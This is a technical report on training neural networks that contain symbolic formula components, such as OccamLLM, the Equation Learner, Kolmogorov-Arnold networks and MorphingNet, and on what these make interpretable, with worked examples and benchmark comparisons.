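# Neural Networks with a Differentiable Symbolic Component: How They Are Trained and What Becomes Interpretable

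## What neurosymbolic systems are, and why formulas are hard to train

A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with explicit symbols and rules, such as formulas or logic. The network processes inputs for which nobody can write good rules, such as photographs or everyday sentences, while the symbolic part handles the parts of the task that have exact rules, which people may want to check.

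*OccamLLM* (Dugan, Jiménez-Benetó and colleagues, 2024) puts a calculator inside a language model. In the paper's example, the model reads a text about 6 apples and 7 apples. At the point where the total should appear, a small trained module turns the model's internal numbers into calculator settings that select addition. A text parser passes on the 6 and the 7, the calculator computes 6 + 7, and 13 goes into the reply. Later in the same text, somebody eats two apples, so the settings select subtraction and the calculator computes 13 − 2.

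The calculator is a *symbolic component*, a part whose computation a person can write out as a formula or a rule. The language model is the *host network*, the ordinary neural network that surrounds, feeds or controls the symbolic component. A reader who sees "6 + 7" knows exactly what the component did, but no formula describes how the host network got from a sentence about apples to a plus sign.

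People use the word "neurosymbolic" loosely. In *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, De Smet and De Raedt (2025) complain of an "alphabet soup" of systems with no generally accepted formal definition, and they prefer a strict usage that ties the symbols to logical reasoning. Their definition combines a logical formula, which picks out the admissible combinations of facts, with a weighting, usually neural, which gives the system's degree of belief in each combination. The system then adds up (in general, integrates) the weights of the admissible combinations. Simple arithmetic is not logical reasoning of this kind. A broader usage includes it for a practical reason, which is that arithmetic formulas and logical rules create the same obstacle to training when they are put into a network.

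### Weights, loss and gradients

A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers with many adjustable constants, called *weights*. Text and images are converted to numbers first. The network works in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The next layer does the same with the results.

The *loss* is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples, such as the squared difference between the output and the right answer. The *gradient* is a list of slopes, one per weight, that measure how fast the loss rises or falls as each weight increases slightly. *Gradient descent* moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this, often millions of times.

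The smallest possible network has one weight *w* that multiplies its input. Suppose a training example has input 2 and correct output 6. With *w* = 2.9, the output is 5.8 and the squared error is 0.04. The slope of the error with respect to *w* is 2 × (5.8 − 6) × 2 = −0.8, so increasing *w* slightly reduces the error. Subtracting a tenth of the slope from *w* gives 2.98, which changes the output to 5.96 and reduces the error to 0.0016.

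A network with billions of weights has too many slopes to work out one at a time. *Backpropagation* computes all of them in a single backward pass. It starts at the loss and works back through the layers, multiplying the slopes of successive steps together (the chain rule of calculus), so every step must have a slope.

This kind of training produces only weights. *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, gives reasons why that makes a network hard to explain. Its behaviour depends on many weights jointly. Its layers compound one another, so the effects of a local change can be hard to trace. And a large network can rely on correlations that predict well but mean nothing to its users.

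### Formulas, primitives and expression graphs

A *primitive* is a basic operation used to build formulas, such as addition, sine or maximum. Even a small set of primitives can produce many formulas. Makke and Chawla (2023) point out in *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* that addition, subtraction, multiplication and the constants 1 and −1 are enough to generate every polynomial in one variable with integer coefficients.

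An *expression graph* is a diagram without loops that shows which primitive takes which inputs. For *x*₁*x*₂ − 2*x*₃, one multiplication takes *x*₁ and *x*₂, another takes 2 and *x*₃, and a subtraction takes the two products. Each graph specifies one formula, so choosing a graph settles the formula. (The reverse does not quite hold for functions: *x* + *x* and 2*x* have different graphs and always agree.)

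*Symbolic regression* is the task of finding a formula, including its structure and constants, that fits given data. Makke and Chawla illustrate it with the electric force *F* between two particles with charges *q*₁ and *q*₂ at distance *r*. A weighted sum of the three inputs is easy to read but almost certainly wrong. A neural network would predict the force well, but its formula is hard to read because it consists of nested weighted sums and nonlinear functions. An ideal symbolic regression returns Coulomb's law, *k q*₁*q*₂/*r*², with the correct value of *k*. Patrick Langley's program BACON had already rediscovered a version of this law in the late 1970s.

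### Four ways to combine networks and symbols

One arrangement keeps the symbolic component outside the network. A language model writes a call to a calculator or theorem prover, which computes the answer and returns it as text. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, consider symbolic tools central to the current generation of frontier models. Dugan and colleagues (2024) objected to having the model write code, because generating the code token by token delays the answer and running code written by a model is a security risk. Calling a plain calculator also causes a delay but carries hardly any of the security risk.

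Rules can also go into the training loss. If a hospital wants a network never to rate a pregnant patient with diabetes as low risk, its engineers can add a term to the loss that grows whenever the network does so. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to make such ratings less likely. Marra and colleagues stress that training can trade this penalty off against the rest of the loss, and that the penalty alone doesn't guarantee the network will follow the rule on future inputs. After training, the rule remains only as an influence on the weights, so there is no explicit rule to read when the network rates a new patient.

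Other researchers train a network in the usual way and then fit a formula to its behaviour. When the formula approximates what part of the network does, this is called *symbolic distillation*. The fitting does not change the network, and the formula may describe it accurately or poorly.

The remaining option is to build the symbolic component into the network, so that the output depends on what the formula computes. The calculator in the apple example works this way, and the rest of this report is mainly about such components.

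Of the 273 studies from 2017 to mid-2025 that Stan and colleagues classified, 79 extract symbols from a trained network, 71 inject symbolic knowledge during training and 123 are hybrids, which include both systems with built-in symbolic components and systems that call outside solvers. These categories overlap. Stan and colleagues list rules compiled into a network's layers once as a type of hybrid and once as a type of injection. Either label is defensible, because the rules are put in before training and are still there afterwards.

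### Why a formula resists gradient descent

Gradient descent can adjust a constant in a formula, such as from 2.9 to 3, but it has no comparable way to change a plus into a times. *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) gives the example of *x* × ((*y* − 4.2) + *z*), where gradient descent can tune the 4.2 but can't move from one expression to another, because the space of expressions is not differentiable.

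Suppose the right answer for 6 and 7 is 13, but the component currently multiplies. Its output is 42, so the squared error is 29² = 841. Replacing multiplication with addition would reduce the error to zero. But there is no operation between the two that is slightly more like addition, so there is no slope to follow, and the error of 841 does not indicate that addition would do better than subtraction. On some inputs, such as 2 and 2, addition and multiplication even give the same result. Gao, Yi and Sun (2026), in *MorphingNet*, call the exchange of one library function for another "a discrete swap". Montazerin, Ortega and Srivastava (2026), in *SMILE*, say that methods that search among formulas directly converge slowly because a gradient cannot guide such jumps.

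Trying every formula is feasible only for very short ones. *On Neural Differential Equations* roughly estimates the number of possible expressions as the number of binary trees with *n* vertices, (2*n*)!/((*n*+1)! *n*!), which is 16,796 for *n* = 10 and about 6.6 billion for *n* = 20. This counts only the shapes of the trees, and choosing a primitive for each vertex adds even more possibilities than the shapes do. The longest target in AI Feynman, a standard collection of physics equations, has 40 nodes, and *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) estimates that there are about 1.4 × 10³² ways to label that one fixed tree.

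Virgolin and Pissis (2022) proved in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every instance of the problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size, as many in the field had assumed. This result concerns the worst case, so a method may still find many of the formulas scientists care about. The traditional method is *genetic programming*, which keeps a population of formulas, mutates and recombines them, and favours those that fit the data better. It works but is slow: on a million data points, Gao and colleagues measured a median of 11.8 hours per problem for Operon, one of the fastest such programs, against about five minutes for their own gradient-trained network on a graphics processor.

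The main reason to train a formula inside a larger network with gradients is probably that the rest of the network learns from them too; speed matters less. Costa, Dangovski and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Neural Models for Symbolic Regression at Scale*, note that genetic programming does not integrate easily with deep learning. They also found that backpropagation through some primitives, such as division or sine, made training considerably harder. This is not surprising, since dividing by a number near zero gives very large values, and a sine wave has a local minimum in every period where training can get stuck.

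Researchers have found three ways around the jump from one primitive to another. Montazerin and colleagues blend all the primitives, using trainable gates to set how much each contributes, and prune the parts that are unnecessary. Gao and colleagues give each function a continuously variable shape, so that an exponential becomes a damped oscillation as one parameter moves away from zero. Costa and colleagues keep the formulas discrete and learn probabilities over them. Their network, OccamNet (the calculator in the apple example), is trained by sampling formulas and making the ones that fit well more probable.

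In each case, the gradient adjusts a continuous quantity (a gate, a shape parameter or a probability). The primitives themselves do not always need to be differentiable. Marra and colleagues list the belief that a symbolic component must be differentiable among the field's misconceptions. Training needs gradients with respect to the neural network's weights, but some methods get these without differentiating the symbolic computation. For example, when the weights control only the probability of choosing a formula, the formula can contain steps and jumps.

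### What counts as interpretable

Training a formula is worth the effort only if somebody learns something by reading it. As a workable definition, a system is interpretable to a person to the extent that the person can correctly say what it computed and predict what it would compute on other inputs. Someone who reads "6 + 7" can say that the component added the two numbers, and can predict that the same formula applied to 60 and 70 gives 130.

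The literature mostly treats a model as interpretable if a person can predict its output. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, call a model *simulatable* if a human can reasonably inspect the whole model at once and calculate its output for a given input, and they name symbolic regression as a method that aims at this. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) expresses the idea as a comparison of two procedures. A person can translate the input into human terms and work out the answer with a mental model, or can run the real model and translate its answer. If the two procedures always give the same result, the person can predict the model.

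But prediction alone is too weak a test. Anyone who can add can predict that a calculator will answer 13 without knowing how it works. The same problem arises when researchers use language models in place of human readers to test explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes these tests as attempts to reproduce a model's behaviour on held-out inputs, and warns in its subtitle that the simulators "can bypass explanations", in which case a correct prediction tells you little about the explanation.

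A formula can also be too complicated to understand. Gao and colleagues report one trained network whose formula had 48 operations and 519 constants. The formula described the network's computation exactly, but no person could have predicted anything from it unaided. A simplification step then reduced it to 0.796 *e*^(*z*₂) sin *z*₁, where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are weighted sums of the inputs. Stan and colleagues point out that symbolic form does not guarantee interpretability, which also depends on the size of the expression, the notation and whether the names in it mean anything to the reader.

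A formula can be part of a model or be fitted to it afterwards. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) separated *transparency*, which concerns how a model works, from *post-hoc explanation*, which someone adds to a finished model. If a component computes *k q*₁*q*₂/*r*², the formula is the computation. But if a researcher fits Coulomb's law to the outputs of an ordinary network that approximates the force, the formula describes the network only where the fit holds. At distances outside the tested range, the network may well give a different answer, and a reader could not tell this from the formula.

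A network with a symbolic component is readable by construction only in that component. Marra and colleagues note that explanations drawn from the symbolic part are faithful to its computation but do not by themselves explain how the neural part produced its symbols. In the apple example, 6 + 7 correctly explains where the 13 came from, but not why the host network selected addition or whether it would do so again if the sentence were worded differently.

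## Networks whose units are mathematical functions

In an ordinary network, all the units in a layer usually apply the same nonlinear function. *Extrapolation and learning equations* (Martius and Lampert, 2016) describes a network, the Equation Learner (EQL), whose units apply different functions taken from the formulas of physics. Some units compute a sine or a cosine, some multiply two numbers, and some pass their input on unchanged. The weights determine which of these functions appear in the formula the network learns. If every weight leading out of the sine units is zero, the formula contains no sine, and gradient descent can reach that result by gradually shrinking those weights.

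### The Equation Learner

Each layer works in two steps. A linear map forms weighted sums *z* of the previous layer's outputs *y*, and the units then apply their functions to these sums. For a layer *l* with one identity unit, one sine unit and one product unit, the equations are

*z*⁽ˡ⁾ = *W*⁽ˡ⁾ *y*⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + *b*⁽ˡ⁾

*y*⁽ˡ⁾ = (*z*₁, sin *z*₂, *z*₃ · *z*₄)

Here *W* holds the weights and *b* holds the biases, the constants that the map adds to the sums. The product unit takes two sums, so the three units need four sums. The first layer starts from the inputs *x*, and the network ends with a linear map.

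Consider the target *y* = 2 sin(*x*₁) *x*₂ + 1 and a network with two hidden layers (layers between the inputs and the final map), each with the three units above. This network has 23 weights and 9 biases. The target needs only five of the weights and one bias:

| Layer | Connections that survive | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | *x*₁ to the sine unit, weight 1; *x*₂ to the identity unit, weight 1 | sin *x*₁ and *x*₂ |
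| Second hidden layer | each of these results to one input of the product unit, weight 1 | sin(*x*₁) · *x*₂ |
| Output | product unit to the output, weight 2; bias 1 | 2 sin(*x*₁) *x*₂ + 1 |

For *x*₁ = π/6 and *x*₂ = 3, the first layer gives 0.5 and 3, the second gives 1.5, and the output is 4. Everything else in the network is zero, so a reader can write down the formula by following the remaining connections. Trained weights are rarely this simple. Any four weights along the path through the product unit give the same formula if they multiply to 2.

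Martius and Lampert's larger networks had ten units of each type per layer. They also included units that apply the S-shaped sigmoid function used in ordinary networks, but training mostly switched these units off because the physical equations behind the data contained no such function. A product unit multiplies only two numbers, so the network's depth limits the degree of the polynomials it can build to 2 with one hidden layer and 4 with two.

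### Sparsity penalties and pruning

Fitting the data does not by itself make the other 18 weights vanish. With noisy data, a network can nearly always lower its training error a little by using all of them. EQL therefore has a *sparsity penalty*, a term in the loss that pushes unneeded weights to zero:

*L* = (1/*N*) Σ (*ŷ*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)² + *λ* Σ |*w*|

The first sum is the squared error over the *N* training examples, and the second adds up the sizes of all the weights. The constant *λ* sets how strongly the weights are penalized for their size. A weight shrinks if it does not reduce the error enough to offset its penalty.

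Martius and Lampert apply the penalty only in the middle of training to limit its side effects. For the first quarter of training, *λ* is zero. The penalty pulls on every weight with the same force, however small the weight is, while the pull from the error is often weak along a path whose other weights are small. If the penalty were on from the start, many weights would go to zero and stay there before training could establish whether the formula needs them. The penalty is then on until 95% of the training is over. For the last 5%, it is off again, and the program holds every weight smaller than 0.001 in absolute value at exactly zero while the others continue to train. This corrects the formula's constants, which the penalty makes too small. For example, if a single weight should be 3 and its input is 1, the loss (*w* − 3)² + 0.1|*w*| has its minimum at *w* = 2.95.

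The cut-off at 0.001 is necessary because gradient descent almost never makes a weight exactly zero. The slope of |*w*| is +1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so a step of 0.001 takes a weight of 0.0004 to −0.0006, and the next step takes it back. Without the cut-off, each such weight would add a spurious term to the formula.

Kim, Lu and colleagues (2019) also put an EQL behind an image-reading network in *Integration of Neural Network-Based Symbolic Regression in Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery*. They tried two penalties that discriminate more sharply between large and small weights. The first is the square root of |*w*|. Its slope is 0.5 at a weight of 1 but 5 at a weight of 0.01, so it pushes small weights toward zero more strongly than large ones. They smoothed it below 0.01, where the slope would otherwise grow without limit. The second penalty approximates a count of the nonzero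 weights. A count has no useful slope, so they multiplied each weight by a random gate between 0 and 1 and trained the gate's probability of being open.

When training succeeds, the learned formula also holds outside the range of the data. Martius and Lampert trained an EQL on 1,000 noisy samples of a pendulum's motion. It returned 0.103 *x*₂ and sin(−*x*₁); the true expressions were *x*₂/9.81 and −sin *x*₁. Inside the training range, an ordinary network was nearly as accurate, with a typical error of 0.014 compared with EQL's 0.010. On inputs up to twice as far from zero, the ordinary network's error rose to 0.364, while EQL's was 0.016. They also trained EQL on measured X-ray energies of the chemical elements, for which no exact formula exists. When they selected for both accuracy and brevity, they got a formula in which energy is proportional to the square of the atomic number. This is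 Moseley's law, the known main relationship.

### When training finds the wrong formula

A *local minimum* is a setting of the weights that no small change improves, although a better setting exists elsewhere. Local minima matter little in an ordinary network, because most of them perform almost as well as the best setting. They matter more when the network is meant to find a formula, because a formula that performs almost as well may still be the wrong one.

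Martius and Lampert included (1/3)((1 + *x*₂) sin(π*x*₁) + *x*₂*x*₃*x*₄) among their test targets. In nine of ten runs, the network learned an approximation built around a cosine, which fitted the training data but failed outside it. When they removed the cosine units, the network found the correct formula every time. Adding primitives can therefore make the search harder, and someone who doesn't already know the formula can't tell which ones to remove.

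The preference for short formulas can also mislead. For another target, the network imitated a product of *x*₂ and a cosine by adding a sine and a cosine of mixed inputs. This took five active units where the true formula needs at least six. The same trick works on the example above. The expression

1 + 2.5 cos(*x*₁ − 0.4*x*₂) − 2.5 cos(*x*₁ + 0.4*x*₂)

equals 1 + 5 sin(*x*₁) sin(0.4*x*₂). As long as *x*₂ stays between −1 and 1, it differs from the target by at most 0.053. At *x*₂ = 4, the factor in front of sin *x*₁ is 5 when it should be 8. This wrong formula needs two units in one hidden layer, and the right one needs three units in two layers, so a count of active units favours the wrong one.

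Kim and colleagues counted how often training succeeds by starting it from 20 random settings for each of ten simple targets:

| Target | Correct with the square-root penalty | Correct with the gated count |
|---|---|---|
| *x*² | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| *x*³ | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| *xy*/2 + *z*/2 | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| exp(−*x*²) | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Rates like these are tolerable when the network is small. A training run took under a minute on a single graphics card, so they repeated it, and they put several copies of each unit into every layer to make a bad start less likely. The correct formula then stands out because its error beyond the training range is orders of magnitude lower than that of its rivals. That test needs data from beyond the range, but Sahoo, Lampert and Martius (2018), in *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control*, found that about 40 such points were enough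 to pick the right network from over a hundred candidates. Once they had these points, taking the number of active units into account made the choice worse.

Deeper formulas are much harder to find. *Hardware-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Networks with the Exp-Minus-Log Operator* (Ipek, 2026) describes Andrzej Odrzywołek's result that the single operation exp(*x*) − ln(*y*), together with the constant 1, can build every standard elementary function. All units can then be identical, so there is no choice between primitives to make. Ipek reports that training from random starts recovered every formula at depth two but fewer than 1% at depth five, partly because nested exponentials overflow. Using a single universal primitive clearly does not remove the difficulty of the search.

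Morina, Scholl and Holler (2026), in *Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data*, prove a theorem that supports EQL. It covers a family of networks, including EQL-type designs, used to recover the differential equation behind a set of measurements. If the network can express such an equation, minimising the loss recovers one consistent with the data in the limit of complete, noiseless measurements. Under a further condition, this is the one true equation. The theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach the minimum, and most of the runs above failed at that step.

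### Division and logarithms

The first EQL had no division, square root or logarithm, all of which can disrupt training. A quotient and its slope both become extreme when the denominator is near zero, so a single training example can disrupt all the weights. Negative numbers have no real logarithm or square root, and the sums inside a network can become negative during training. But leaving these functions out limited the equations EQL could learn. The equations for a pendulum on a moving cart contain a division, and EQL's error on them far from the training data was 0.180, hardly better than the 0.195 of an ordinary network.

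Sahoo and colleagues added a guarded division in the output layer. It returns *a*/*b* when *b* is above a threshold *θ* and zero otherwise, and a penalty of *θ* − *b* pushes smaller denominators up towards the threshold. The threshold falls as 1/√(*t* + 1), where *t* is the number of passes through the data, so the guarded division gradually becomes ordinary division. Every 50 passes, they also train on random inputs without target outputs, some from outside the data range, and penalise only denominators below the threshold and implausibly large outputs.

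With this change, the network found sin(π*x*₁)/(*x*₂² + 1) in ten of ten runs. On the cart and pendulum, its median error outside the training range was 0.06, against 0.18 for an ordinary network, though one run in ten failed badly. A controller then used the learned equations to simulate possible moves and swing the pendulum upright. Two 20-second recordings of random motion usually provided enough data for this, although the pendulum never came near upright in them. A controller that used an ordinary network instead never balanced the pendulum.

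The guard works only if the denominator is positive everywhere, which rules out 1/*x* on data from both sides of zero. *Complex Equation Learner* (Garmaev, Gauché and Fink, 2026) shows why simply removing the guard does not help. Suppose the target is 1/*x* and the model is 1/(*x* + *a*), so *a* should become zero. Each data point contributes a term proportional to *a*/(*x*(*x* + *a*)³) to the slope of the loss. For *a* = 0.5, the points *x* = 1 and *x* = −1 contribute 0.15 and 4, which are positive and so lower *a*. But *x* = −0.25 contributes −128, which raises *a*. Every point between −*a* and 0 has this effect, so the contributions may cancel out or move *a* away from zero.

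They fix this by letting the weights be complex numbers during training. If a weight has real part *a* and imaginary part *c*, the real part of 1/(*x* + *a* + *ic*) is (*x* + *a*)/((*x* + *a*)² + *c*²). This expression never exceeds 1/(2|*c*|) in size, so the weight can move around the singularity through the complex plane. A penalty on imaginary parts brings the weights back to real numbers by the end of training. Complex numbers also help with logarithms and roots, which are then defined for negative inputs. For example, ln(−2) = ln 2 + *i*π.

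Garmaev and colleagues tested the network on ten formulas, with 128 training points between −2 and 2 and test points between 2 and 4 in absolute value. They compared it with Sahoo's network and with PySR, a widely used genetic-programming system. The mean squared errors outside the training range, averaged over five runs, include these:

| Target | EQL with division | PySR | Complex Equation Learner |
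|---|---|---|---|
| 2.48*x*² + 1.92*x* − 0.68 | 130 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| −2.05 log(1.56*x*² − 0.55*x* − 2.15) | 750 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| (0.53 − 2.94*x*)/(2.32*x* + 1.80) | 1,800 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| (2.84*x*² + 1.84*x* − 2.33)/(−0.66*x*² + 2.94*x* + 1.35) | 84 | 2.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The complex network's average error stayed below 10⁻⁶ on all ten targets. PySR was more accurate on six, but it failed on the last row, and the complex network had no comparable failure. The complex network's margin over the older EQL is probably exaggerated, because Garmaev and colleagues trained EQL for 10,000 passes and their own network for 350,000. EQL failed even on a plain quadratic, which contains no division or logarithm.

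The formulas come out correct but untidy. For the third target the network returned

0.79672*x*/(−*x* − 0.77586) − 0.47051 − 0.5935/(−*x* − 0.77586)

which does reduce to the target when a reader puts everything over one denominator. For the fourth, a stray 0.00017*x* survived the pruning. Garmaev and colleagues describe the dilemma: early or aggressive pruning can permanently remove a correct part of the formula, and cautious pruning leaves debris. Sines remain hard as well. When the network has to find the frequency *b* in sin(*bx*), different data points again push in opposite directions, and complex weights do not cure this. None of the ten test formulas contains a sine.

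They also applied the method to the measured vibrations of a steel beam with detachable masses. The formula tracked how two resonances, near 0.75 and 1.18 kHz, shift as masses come off. The researchers chose the formula's general form, a straight line plus a sum of resonance fractions, and the network learned only how each resonance moves. In the printed formula, the denominators of five of the nine fractions reach zero at some of the measured frequencies, where the formula gives an infinite vibration, which is physically impossible. A reader can see this from the formula alone and know not to trust it near those frequencies.

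EQL-type networks are still used as parts of larger systems. *Weak-PDE-Net* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses one to find differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements. An ordinary network smooths the measurements, the symbolic network builds the terms of the equation, and both train together. Training also goes through phases of searching, pruning and tuning, but gradient descent selects the layout of the symbolic network as well.

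### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks: a learned curve on every connection

EQL can only use the functions its designers put in. In 2024, Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and colleagues introduced the *Kolmogorov-Arnold network* (KAN), which learns the functions themselves. It is named after Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, who proved that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be built from sums and functions of one variable.

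A KAN has no fixed functions in its units. Each connection carries its own adjustable curve, and the units only add. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) gives the layer equation as

*x*ⱼ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = Σᵢ *φ*ₗᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾)

where *φ*ₗᵢⱼ is the curve on the connection from unit *i* in layer *l* to unit *j* in the next layer. The curves are usually *splines*, which consist of short polynomial pieces joined smoothly end to end. Training adjusts the coefficients of the pieces, and more pieces allow a more detailed curve.

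A network that only adds needs a detour to multiply. *Symbolic Regression with Multimodal Large Language Models and Kolmogorov Arnold Networks* (2025) describes one: the first layer learns logarithms, a unit adds them, and the second layer learns an exponential. That works for positive numbers. The running example can take negative values, so it needs squares:

2 sin(*x*₁) *x*₂ + 1 = ½(sin *x*₁ + *x*₂)² − ½(sin *x*₁ − *x*₂)² + 1

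A KAN with two hidden units can represent the exact form of this function. Two sines and two straight lines lead into the hidden units, and two parabolas lead out. A reader of these six curves would have to recognise the algebraic identity to see that the network multiplies. The follow-up, KAN 2.0, added units that multiply directly.

After training, a program produces the formula by comparing each learned curve with a list of known functions and substituting the best match, such as a sine for a curve that looks like one. This is a small case of symbolic distillation inside the network, and it can fail. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* notes that accurate predictions do not guarantee that the curves resemble simple functions, and proposes mixing known functions in with the splines during training. On eight test problems without noise, Gao and colleagues found that the median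 error rose from 0.0049 with the splines to 0.015 with the exported formulas.

The splines are already a formula, but an unreadable one. A cubic spline with ten pieces has 13 adjustable coefficients, so the six curves above would have 78 in total. Many people use KANs only for their accuracy. *SW-KAN* (2026) states that KANs need far fewer parameters than ordinary networks of the same accuracy when fitting functions and solving differential equations, and that other families of curves, such as wavelets, can replace the splines.

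### MorphingNet: functions that change shape

MorphingNet, which Gao and colleagues presented in October 2026, also learns the shape of each function, but every shape it can learn is described by a single closed formula with a few parameters. Each unit applies its function to *z*, a weighted sum of the raw inputs and everything computed so far. Other parts of each layer multiply two such sums. There are two kinds of unit, and each network uses only one kind.

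The rational unit computes *P*(*z*)/(1 + *Q*(*z*)²), where *P* and *Q* are polynomials. Its denominator is never less than 1, so the unit cannot blow up and needs none of the guards that division required in EQL. The other kind, the complex exponential-logarithm unit, computes

*J*(*z*) = (exp(*q* · *L*(*z*)) − 1)/*q*, with *L*(*z*) = log(1 + *βz*)/*β* and *q* = *α* + *iω*

The three real numbers *α*, *ω* and *β* set the shape, and the unit passes on both the real and the imaginary part of the result. As *β* goes to zero, *L*(*z*) becomes simply *z*. The unit is then an exponential if *ω* is also zero. If *α* is zero instead, Euler's formula exp(*iωz*) = cos *ωz* + *i* sin *ωz* makes the real part sin(*ωz*)/*ω*. A path from one to the other, with *β* = 0 throughout, looks like this:

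| *α* | *ω* | Real part of *J*(*z*) | Value at *z* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | exp(*z*) − 1 | 1.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | exp(*z*/2)(cos(*z*/2) + sin(*z*/2)) − 1 | 1.24 |
| 0 | 1 | sin *z* | 0.84 |

The middle row is an oscillation that grows with *z*. Every intermediate setting is also a valid function with its own error, so the loss has a slope in *α* and *ω*, and gradient-based training can move from an exponential to a sine in small steps. A nonzero *β* gives power laws. For example, with *α* = 2, *ω* = 0 and *β* = 1, the unit computes ((1 + *z*)² − 1)/2. As *q* goes to zero, the unit becomes a logarithm.

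Training follows the same pattern as EQL but uses stronger methods. The first 200 steps have no sparsity penalty. After that, one penalty acts on individual weights and another acts on all of a unit's outgoing weights together, which removes whole units. Gao and colleagues use a second-order method, which estimates the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, and each step can set a weight to exactly zero. No single pruning threshold suits every problem, so they prune the trained network at up to 31 levels, refit each version, and choose the shortest formula among those practically as accurate as the best.

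The same target, 2 sin(*x*₁) *x*₂ + 1, illustrates this. A one-layer network cannot multiply a sine by *x*₂, so its error stays too high. A two-layer network has six units per layer and needs only one of them. The penalty removes the other units, and a refit removes a leftover weight from *x*₂ to the sine. The program never has to train a three-layer network.

### From 519 constants to one line

A trained MorphingNet is already a formula, but usually a long one. A rational unit can only approximate a sine with a ratio of polynomials, and several units may jointly represent one function or partly cancel each other. A separate rewriting step shortens the formula. It tries replacing a unit with a function from a list (sine, exponential, logarithm, square root and so on), merging terms that depend on the same weighted sum, expressing a group of products with fewer products, and deleting terms.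 After a replacement, it can refit all the remaining constants together. The program accepts a change only if it shortens the formula and keeps the error on separate data either within 10% of the original formula's error or below a small fixed tolerance. In the running example, the program replaces the ratio of polynomials with a sine plus a straight line, then deletes the line because it contributes almost nothing.

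The formula with 519 constants from the previous section came from a network trained on a million examples with 50 inputs each. In full, the rewritten version is

*y* = 0.796 exp(*z*₂) sin *z*₁

*z*₁ = 0.621 − 0.234*x*₂ − 0.173*x*₃ + 1.72*x*₄

*z*₂ = 0.0647*x*₁ − 0.121*x*₂ + 0.0423*x*₃

Only four of the 50 inputs remain, and a reader can now see that the output oscillates with one combination of them and that another combination sets the size of the oscillation.

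To see how often this works, Gao and colleagues rewrote 138 trained formulas for synthetic data whose generating formulas they knew. The list contained the functions the target needed in 104 cases, and rewriting recovered the generating formula in 96 of those. Five of the eight failures kept the similar-looking hyperbolic tangent where the target had an exponential. The remaining 34 targets used two functions missing from the list, the error function and a Bessel function. Rewriting recovered none of these targets exactly, but its substitutes were accurate to better than one part in a million. A missing function therefore does less harm than in EQL, where it can ruin the fit, but the reader still gets a close approximation instead of the true formula.

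### How accurate these networks are

SRBench, a standard benchmark for symbolic regression, includes 130 problems with known formulas, 116 from Richard Feynman's physics lectures and 14 from Steven Strogatz's work on dynamical systems. A method solves a problem if its formula accounts for more than 99.9% of the variation in noise-free test data. The percentages of problems solved, by the amount of noise in the training data, are:

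| Method | No noise | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MorphingNet, rational units | 97.0 | 96.8 | 96.3 | 70.1 |
| MorphingNet, complex units | 95.3 | 94.8 | 92.8 | 66.4 |
| MRGP (genetic programming) | 88 | 87 | 83 | 3 |
| Operon (genetic programming) | 85 | 86 | 85 | 68 |

With rational units, MorphingNet solved 96 to 97% of the problems at the three lower noise levels, while no published method in the comparison solved more than 88%. At the highest noise level, its lead over Operon is within the variation between runs. The published results come from the benchmark's 2021 release, so the table does not compare MorphingNet with newer search programs. The table also measures the formulas' accuracy but not their readability. Before rewriting, the median formula from the noise-free problems had 59 operations and 216 constants.

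Gao and colleagues also ran several methods themselves on a common set of eight problems. These are the median errors, with the median length of the noise-free formulas:

| Method | Error without noise | Error with noise | Operations / constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| MorphingNet, rational units | 0.000008 | 0.0040 | 30 / 130 |
| Operon | 0.0001 | 0.0055 | 13 / 16 |
| EQL | 0.0095 | 0.024 | 31 / 46 |
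| KAN 2.0, exported formula | 0.015 | 0.017 | 33 / 34 |

The test covered only eight problems, and the people who ran it had developed one of the methods. Still, MorphingNet and the older networks differ by a factor of about a thousand on clean data. On noisy data the factor falls to between four and six, and Operon's formulas are nearly as accurate as MorphingNet's and much shorter.

Flexible shapes also make it harder to justify predictions outside the data, which EQL was originally designed to make. Martius and Lampert restricted their units to functions common in physics, hoping that a formula that fit in one region would hold in others. Gao and colleagues do not promise this, and point out that if *f* fits the training points *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, so does *f*(*x*) + *c*(*x* − *x*₁)…(*x* − *x*ₙ) for every *c*. These functions can differ enormously elsewhere, and the data alone are not enough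 to choose between them. One way to choose is to prefer short formulas built from familiar functions, but this is reliable only to the extent that real systems follow such formulas.

MorphingNet's training method also makes it harder to use as a component of a larger network. Part of the computation in each second-order step grows with the cube of the number of parameters. This is manageable for Gao and colleagues' networks, which have between a hundred and two thousand parameters, but a host network may have billions. EQL needs only backpropagation, so the gradient can pass through its formula into whatever network supplies the inputs.

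## OccamNet as a probability distribution over formulas

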